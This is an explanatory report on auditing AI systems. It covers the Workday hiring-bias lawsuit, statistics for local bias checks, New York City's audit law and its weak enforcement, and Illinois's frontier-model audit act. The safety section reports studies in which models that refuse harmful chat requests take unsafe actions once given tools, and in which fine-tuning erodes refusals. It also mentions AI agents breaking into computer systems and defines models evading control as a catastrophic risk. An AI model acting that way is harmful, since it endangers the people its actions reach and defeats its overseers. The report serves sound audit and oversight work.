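*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor is liable as well. Derek Mobley and other job seekers are suing Workday, which supplied the software, rather than the employers that rejected them. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make it directly liable under federal discrimination law.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination. Workday argued that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin did not accept this as a reason to separate the claims, because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). This early test was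 lenient. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that courts look more closely once the two sides have exchanged evidence.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Lin also let plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to identify people with disabilities (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

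On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and opposed wider classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

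The case shows why an employer should keep its own records. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the two sides exchanged doesn't include applicants' ages. A New York bias audit would not have filled that gap. An employer that logs which features it switched on, and when, can at least establish whether the software scored a particular applicant.

Workday's defense also bears on shared audits, because if outcomes depend mainly on each customer's settings and recruiters, a pooled audit reveals little about any one customer. A vendor that has told all its customers to rely on one audit may find it awkward to argue in court that their uses of the tool are too different to judge together. A ruling that the vendor was the employers' agent would add a defendant without releasing the employers.

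## Testing whether a shared result holds for one deployer

New York's section 5-302 covers only whether an employer may legally use a vendor's audit report. The employer still has to find out whether the result applies to its own applicants. It can compare its use of the tool with the use that was audited and repeat the measurement on its own records, then decide whether to rely on the report, supplement it or commission a new audit.

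### Comparing the audited use with the local one

| What to compare | A difference that matters | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The vendor, or its supplier, has replaced the model | Ask for the auditor's main tests on the new version |
| Settings | The employer added its own questions or switched on an untested feature | Test the tool with those settings |
| Use | The auditor examined hiring, and the employer uses the tool for promotions | Commission a new audit |
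| Population | The audited applicants were mostly graduates, and the employer hires warehouse workers | Repeat the measurement on local applicants |
| Cut-off | The employer advances a much smaller share of applicants | Recalculate the ratio at the employer's cut-off |
| Human involvement | Recruiters reviewed every rejection in the audited use, but the employer rejects automatically | Measure results both before and after any human review |

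Cut-offs need particular care because customers may use the same score differently. Bommasani and colleagues describe how pymetrics normally split applicants at a score of 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend". Some clients split the recommended group further to identify the "highly recommended", and others used five tiers. An employer that interviews only the top tier learns little from a ratio calculated for everyone above 0.5.

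If an employer says that people make the final decision, someone should also count how often those people overrule the software. The positions in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications each on average, too many for recruiters to read.

The employer then calculates the auditor's measure on its own records, using the same definitions. If the auditor counted people who gave up partway through, the employer must count them too, or the two ratios won't be comparable.

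If everything matches and the local result is consistent with the report, the employer can rely on it. If one or two things differ, such as the cut-off, and the employer can test them separately, those tests can supplement the report. The employer needs a new audit if it makes a different kind of decision with the tool, if the vendor has replaced the model and won't repeat the tests, or if the local records show a large gap that the report doesn't explain.

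### Two invented examples of pooling

The four employers below are invented. All of them use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| A and B pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.945 |
| Employer C | 480 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Employer D | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 1.00 |
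| C and D pooled | 520 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 | 0.54 |

Employer B's *z* is 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its gap. But A has ten times as many applicants, so the pooled ratio is 0.945, which looks harmless. The pooled *z* is only 1.3, so a significance test in the pooled audit wouldn't have revealed B's gap either.

C and D show the opposite error. Each selects women and men at the same rate, 60% at C and 20% at D. But most of the men applied to C and most of the women applied to D, so the pooled ratio falls to 0.54. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The low ratio may still be worth investigating, for instance to find out why so few women apply to C, but it isn't evidence that the tool disadvantages women at either employer.

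An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing men and women within each employer before adding up the results. If A and B had selected women at the same rate as men, A would have selected 10 more women and B 20 more, a total shortfall of 30. C and D have no shortfall. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar calculation for the pymetrics positions that showed adverse impact. If every group in those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. The total can still mislead if shortfalls at some employers cancel out surpluses at others, so the auditor should keep each employer's figure.

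Grouping results by type of job can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across the management positions in the pymetrics data, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 9 of the 34 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure each position separately, and they criticize New York's official example for merging records across jobs and employers.

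### How many applicants a local check needs

A local check can miss a real gap if the employer has too few applicants. Suppose the tool truly selects a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of another, with an average of *p̄*. The number of people the employer needs in each group is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the check 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the gap is real.

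| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 93 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 388 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,565 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,213 |

An employer needs about 390 people per group to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. One with 500 applicants a year, half of them women, would take about 19 months to collect that many, and the vendor may have changed the tool by then. After one year, the employer would have only a 61% chance of detecting the difference. A more selective employer, with rates of 10% and 8%, would need about eight times as many people to detect the same ratio of 0.80.

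A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't rule out a gap. Reporting a range is more informative. Employer B's ratio of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.86, so B can be fairly sure that there is a gap but not of its size.

A small employer can combine its records with those of others that hire for the same job at the same settings. Alternatively, the vendor can run a larger set of past applicants through the employer's configuration. Bommasani and colleagues showed that this is feasible when they had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants against 495 of its models. Such a run tests the employer's model and cut-off on far more people than the employer could recruit. However, those people applied elsewhere, so the employer still has to check whether they resemble its own applicants.

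### Which safety findings carry over from a general model

A company that builds a product on an audited general model can follow the same procedure, but it compares prompts, tools and filters instead of jobs and cut-offs. Unlike an employer, it can send the model as many test requests as it needs.

| Change since the audit | What carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Mostly, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones | How often the product refuses each kind |
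| Added tools | Little can be assumed from refusals in chat | What the product does, as well as what it writes |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing predictable | The full set of safety tests, plus the product's own legal risks |
| Removed filter | Only findings about the model without the filter | The whole product without the filter |
| Silent update | Unknown until somebody tests it | A fixed set of requests, on a schedule |

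A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a company places before each user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, with several wordings of each. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones it refuses. They calculated

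*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) and *c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Prompts had only small effects on *d′*, which averaged 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under prompts that stressed evidence. Most other differences weren't significant. Prompts had a larger effect on *c*, which averaged 0.55 when they stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing. In all 13 models, *c* was lower with the second kind of prompt. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, but also refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without making them reliably better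 at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

An auditor's finding that one model distinguishes requests better than another may therefore still hold under a new prompt, but the exact refusal rate probably won't. The evidence is much weaker for frontier models, because the three tested answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, compared with 850 for the ten open models. A human checker agreed with the automated labels on only 69% of 105 frontier responses.

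Tools pose a bigger problem, because a model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools. Fixed rules flagged 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as retrieving protected patient data. Across five open models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe action once it had tools. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered this rate for every model, from 25% to 3% for one but only from 25% to 23% for another. The versions for models with tools also named the tools, so wording may explain part of the difference between chat and tool use.

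*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text, including commercial ones. Tool use raised the rate of failed refusals for every model on every dataset, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appears when a tool is merely available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

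### Fine-tuning, filters and updates

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, for example on a company's own documents. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields, testing 16 combinations of model and field. They measured how often the models refused harmful requests on seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than before. Training on code produced both the smallest drop, 0.3 percentage points, and the largest, 64.5 points, in different models. Training on mathematics had little effect. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they work for Lexsi Labs, a company whose software library offers fixes for this problem.

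The same paper describes a model for assessing credit risk, fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. On general benchmarks, refusals fell by only 4 points. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, the model refused nothing, and 96% of its responses cited protected attributes such as sex or religion. A lender that repeated only the developer's general safety tests would have missed this.

Other studies find that fine-tuning can also improve results. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on some tests and got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models gave unsafe responses less often than their counterparts,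 but the overall difference was not significant. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, however, reports that strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after training on 5,000 exchanges with customers about bookings.

The choice of test accounts for some of the disagreement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A deployer can't predict the direction of the change from its field or its data, so it has to test each fine-tuned model it releases.

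A deployer that reruns an auditor's tests should use the auditor's grading method. Many safety tests use another model to judge the answers, and the results can depend on how that judge is instructed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the share of one model's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's instructions. A deployer that words the instructions differently could therefore mistake a change in grading for a change in the model.

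Findings about a filtered product don't apply once somebody removes the filter. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports the effect of adding safeguards to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. As plain agents with tools, the models refused none of the harmful tasks in one benchmark. With an added safety step and an explicit option to refuse, but no retraining, they refused more than 90%. They also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless tasks, up from none, which gives a deployer a commercial reason to remove the safeguards.

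An update is *silent* when the developer changes the model behind a service without telling its customers. Outsiders can rarely compare the two versions afterwards, but research on open models suggests that such updates could affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) finds that the safety of OLMo 3, an open model, changed between successive stages of training. It also warns that safety can change without any new training when a user switches a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, so an audit report should record that setting as well as the version number.

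The best protection is a contract that lets the deployer stay on a named version until it has tested the next one. If the developer won't agree, the deployer can send the model a fixed set of requests at regular intervals. To detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% with 80% power, it needs about 435 requests each time, and usually fewer if it compares the answers to each request from one round to the next. It should keep the set private so that nobody trains a model on it.

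### When many deployers share one model and one audit

Suppose an auditor has a one-in-ten chance of missing a certain fault. If 200 employers ordered separate audits whose mistakes were unrelated, about 20 employers would not learn of the fault. If they shared one audit, the average would still be 20, but there would be a 10% chance that none of the 200 learned of it and a 90% chance that they all did.

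Applicants face a similar risk. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan wrote in 2021 that if all employers used the same algorithm, some applicants "might find themselves locked out of the market". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that they presented this as a common concern without explicitly endorsing it. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and others studied a broader version of the problem, in which different models that share components, such as training data, tend to reject the same people.

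In pymetrics' records of real applications, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, got no recommendation for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so unrelated decisions would have rejected only about 3% of people from all four. A more careful comparison, which used each position's own rejection rate, also showed more people rejected everywhere than unrelated decisions would produce. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance predicts.

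Few of these people would have been rejected by every model. In the replay of past applicants, every sampled person got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. But an applicant would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The data can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well.

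Buying from different vendors helps less than employers might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had independently picked applicants at random.

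Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, and getting an interview does not mean getting a job. Employers have limited vacancies, so when several want the same person, the ones who lose out turn to someone else. Kim and colleagues also simulated this. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more, because the favored ones could choose among several offers. Sending many applications also gave people less of an advantage. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* likewise looks at who ends up with a job, and argues that if complete uniformity is fairly benign, milder forms probably are too. This is somewhat reassuring about the market as a whole, but much less so for a person whom the shared model misjudges every time.

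No employer can detect this problem in its own records, and an audit of selection rates can't detect it either. Detecting it requires linking the same applicant's results across employers. Often only the vendor can do that, so for this measurement a shared audit is better than 200 local ones. An auditor working for the vendor could report how many repeat applicants the tool rejected everywhere they applied, alongside the number expected if the decisions were independent.

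### Expiry by date and expiry by change

New York's one-year limit is easy to enforce, because anyone can compare two dates, but it has little to do with whether the result is still true. If a vendor updates its tool every month, an audit describes only one of the twelve versions customers use that year. A second audit may add little if the vendor changes nothing and the applicants stay similar.

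The evidence better supports a limit based on change. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the incoming data, the model and the conditions of use as reasons earlier results stop representing a system. Overlooking such a change can have fatal consequences. Davis and colleagues cite analyses of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Those analyses found that Boeing had updated and deployed control software without adequate review.

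Deployers don't always choose when a change happens. Davis and colleagues also describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A company in that position may have to switch models within days, and its audit of the old model won't cover the replacement.

The weakness of expiry by change is that somebody has to notice the change and decide whether it matters. The vendor usually knows first, but it also pays for the next audit and can describe almost any update as minor. Using both kinds of limit is safer, with a fixed date for changes that nobody noticed and a list of events that end or suspend reliance sooner:

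| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A year passes | New audit |
| New model version, fine-tuning, added tools or a removed filter | Repeat the affected tests before release; new audit if results move by more than a margin set in advance |
| New type of decision | New audit of that use |
| Cut-off moves outside the tested range | Recalculate the ratios |
| A different mix of applicants, or local results that drift | Confirm on fresh records, then investigate |
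| A serious incident, or a newly discovered weakness in similar systems | Suspend reliance on the affected finding until somebody repeats the tests |

Frequent checks will produce false alarms. An employer that tests for a gap every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one significant result in a year, even if the tool treats both groups equally. As with tests of many groups, raising the threshold for *z* to about 2.9 would cut that chance to roughly 5% but make real gaps harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to check the next month's records after a result above 1.96, and to call the auditor only if the gap is still there.

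The contract should define how much a tool can change before an update no longer counts as "minor". For example, the vendor could agree to commission a new audit if any group's impact ratio falls by more than 0.05 on a fixed set of past applicants. The auditor should hold that set and run the comparison, since a vendor that had the set could adjust the tool until it passed.

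## Enforcing an audit duty: New York City's record

New York City was the first place to make private companies commission and publish audits of their hiring software. Researchers ran two related studies of the bias audit law's first six months. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law.

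### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they looked for bias audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about the software. They searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

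| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits before drawing about three-quarters of the pool at random, so the true share of similar employers with a published audit is probably below 5%. Notices may have been more common than the table shows, because the students didn't apply for jobs and couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

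The documents were hard to find. Students often found nothing in half an hour, despite clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the report in a website footer, and others in a careers FAQ or among diversity statements and privacy notices. An applicant with no training and many jobs to apply for would rarely do better than the students.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

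These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output. Two employers can use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, without having to tell anyone, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

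The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. An employer with no visible report may not use hiring software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it chose not to post or posted where nobody can find it. If only the notice is missing, the employer may have emailed it to applicants.

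Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools only for jobs outside New York City. Some employers told applicants on their websites that they didn't rely solely on software, which doesn't by itself exempt them from the law. One employer posted an audit but stated in a long disclaimer that its tool didn't need to be audited.

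### Suspiciously good results

The 18 reports contained 13 different audits, because some employers had posted the same one from their vendor. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold.

Employers may be publishing only the good results, a practice *Null Compliance* treats as likely but unproven. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and didn't reply when the researchers contacted it. Pooling data can also hide low ratios. In addition, auditors omitted 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, under the exception for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

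An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit result even if doing so breaks the law. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a fine. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, so a single continuing violation can cost at most $547,500 a year. If an employer has a 1% chance of being caught in a given year, the expected cost of even that maximum is only about $5,500 a year.

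### What auditors said about the work

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, held between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked poorly. The sample was small, and some firms that had published audits declined to take part.

A common complaint was that the definition of a covered tool left too much open to interpretation. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed this on lobbying by vendors and large employers. In the last round of public comments, advocacy groups had warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt, but industry wanted to keep the wording, and it stayed in. One interviewee said that clients began by asking whether an audit was a good use of their resources.

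Interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients' data for an audit, and others did the calculations, advised on reducing bias or certified other people's audits. Two of those who gave advice refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor shouldn't advise. Another said working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, reasoning that another department counted as independent. The published reports accordingly range from a bare table of ratios to a long review of how a company manages AI.

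Auditors often found it harder to get the records than to do the calculations. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually has the data and has no duty to share it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the records, and others faced confidentiality agreements between vendor and employer. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race and so concluded that their tools couldn't be biased.

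Interviewees described some practices that would make an audit worthless. Auditors often inferred race or sex from names, although DCWP forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. DCWP gives so little guidance on choosing records that, as one interviewee put it, a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

### The Comptroller's audit of DCWP

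The Comptroller's audit, dated December 2, 2025, covered DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period, Hoodline (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of their complaints never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Better phone service might not bring many more complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave a software score.

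DCWP also reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits, so DCWP did not check any that had published nothing.

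The agency had written an enforcement workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. It also didn't ask the city's technology office for help or routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training and better tracking of cases. It also agreed to consult technical experts, monitor the annual deadline, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations, though it might look at some of them.

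DCWP said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a reasonable explanation from an agency that enforces dozens of other laws. But its claim about non-compliance is weak, because DCWP waited for complaints and received two, which gave it little evidence either way.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP may investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no such power, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded it may. DCWP's response fits the Comptroller's view better, since the agency cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority.

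### DCWP and the City Council in 2026

DCWP has become tougher under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, but mostly in areas other than bias audits. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. It also describes a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers prohibited fees. DCWP does not appear to have announced any penalty under the bias audit law in 2026. Its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, plans new rules on subjects including hidden fees, self-storage and delivery workers' pay, but none on hiring tools. DCWP can still enforce the existing rules. In a speech about a week before the Council's October hearing, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasized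 enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

The City Council's hearing on AI on October 5, 2026 lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. It covered ten bills and followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that under the lead bill, a company could not offer or use an AI system in the city until a third party had validated it, and the system would need a "kill switch" that a person controls. Separate bills would give whistleblowers a share of fines and let residents sue over harm from weak safeguards. None of the bills Chen describes would fix the bias audit law.

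The lead bill would create a much broader duty than the bias audit law, which already strains DCWP. Unless the bill defines who may validate a system and gives an agency the staff to check the results, it will probably have the same problems on a larger scale.

Two other Council measures address the problem more directly. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but doesn't change the audit duty. Hoodline describes a separate 2026 bill that would create an AI watchdog office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. A portal would avoid misdirected phone calls, but applicants would still have to know that they had something to complain about.

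### What defenders credit the law with

One interviewee in *Auditing Work* defended the law as a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Several said the law had given clients a reason to document their AI systems, improve their data and discuss how they use AI. Others used it to prepare clients for future laws elsewhere. The law also created a market for auditors and made some information about hiring tools public.

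*Null Compliance* also argues that the law is most likely to change the industry by forcing employers to pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool at all. The one employer that told the researchers it avoided such tools for New York jobs is an example. But nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software there choose more fairly. Most of the evidence of better practice inside companies comes from auditors, who have an interest in believing that their work helps. Neither study could measure whether the law had reduced discrimination.

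### Cheap repairs and their drawbacks

Each of the main failures follows from a choice in the law's design or enforcement. The table gives the cheapest plausible repair for each.

| Design choice | What followed | Cheapest repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Nobody can count the violations | Make every employer that uses a scoring tool name it publicly and, if it has no audit, say why | Lawyers may supply a standard sentence that reveals little |
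| DCWP waits for complaints | Two complaints in two years | Ask a random sample of employers each year which tools they use and how | DCWP needs staff to send the questions and check the answers |
| Fines are modest and the law doesn't say how to count violations | Hiding a bad result can be cheaper than publishing it | State whether a violation is per tool, per job or per applicant | A fine per applicant could ruin a small employer that made an honest mistake |
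| Employers publish on their own websites | Applicants and researchers can't find or compare reports | Require employers to send each report to a central register | Bad results become easier to find, which gives employers more reason to withhold them |
| Employers need not act on a bad result | A tool with a large gap can stay in use | Require a public explanation of any ratio below 0.8 | The explanation could be used in a lawsuit, so employers may write as little as possible |
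| The duty falls on employers, not vendors | Auditors struggle to get records | Allow only tools whose vendors agree by contract to give the auditor the records | Vendors may refuse to serve small employers in the city |

A register is the easiest of these to set up, but on its own it would not show which reports are missing. It would be much more useful if employers also had to list the tools they use without an audit. *Null Compliance* goes further and proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. That would end most arguments about coverage and stop employers from avoiding an audit by giving the software less weight. It would also require audits of tools that barely affect decisions.

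Random checks can be small. If DCWP questioned 100 randomly chosen employers and found violations at 20, it could estimate with 95% confidence that between 13% and 29% of all such employers were breaking the law. That would be a better estimate than anyone has now, and the chance of receiving a letter would give other employers a reason to comply. Higher fines would achieve little before such checks begin, and might tempt more employers to declare themselves exempt.

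Putting the duty on vendors would solve the data problem more directly, and Groves and colleagues suggest that future laws do this. They note that the city has limited power over companies based elsewhere. The Council's lead AI bill is meant to cover such companies by regulating what they market and sell in the city, though courts may have to decide how far that power extends.

The hardest choice is whether to set a minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* suggests that an improved law could set one, even if the number is arbitrary. But a minimum could tempt people to invent passing figures, as in Gujarat, and a fair tool could fail by chance when a group is small. The law could avoid some of these problems by requiring a closer investigation, rather than a ban, when a ratio is low and the group is large enough to judge.

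Any of these repairs will work better if employers are safer publishing an honest audit than hiding it. A safe harbor could make publishing safer by limiting how plaintiffs and regulators may use a published audit against an employer. But it would leave applicants whom the tool had treated unfairly with weaker evidence, and a city can't promise protection from federal lawsuits. A narrower version would waive only the city's own penalties, for employers that publish a bad result and correct the problem by a fixed date.

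## Audit duties for frontier developers in United States law

Illinois is the first state to require audits of the companies that build the most advanced general models, whereas New York City's audit law covers hiring tools. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and the audit duty begins in 2028. The engrossed bill, an earlier official version, has the same audit provisions word for word, so commentary on them still applies.

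No federal law requires frontier developers to have their AI models independently audited. California and Connecticut have focused on approving auditors, while a bill in Congress would license auditors and require developers to use them. Six AI companies have voluntarily promised audits.

### Which developers Illinois covers

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts toward the operations total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A company that first qualifies after the duty takes effect has 90 days to comply.

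A startup with too little revenue to be covered needs no audit, even if its model is as capable as a covered developer's. This spares small companies the cost, but the danger depends on the model rather than its developer's revenue.

The act deals only with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

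- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people is outside the act, however advanced the model behind it.

California and New York already regulate frontier developers in much the same way as Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that all three states use the same revenue threshold, but New York sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people and covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Illinois's annual audit has no equivalent in the California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort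 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Retaining the auditor

Illinois requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The state doesn't license or assign auditors, so a developer can still look for a lenient one.

The act doesn't define "financial interest". An ordinary fee can't count as one, because the act allows it. It is less clear whether a large consulting contract would count, or free use of the developer's models, which METR receives. The ban applies to the audit firm and doesn't expressly cover its staff. The report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, but the act doesn't disqualify those people. Someone who left the developer's safety team a month earlier could therefore lead the audit. California's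 AB 1405 would forbid this for the audits it covers.

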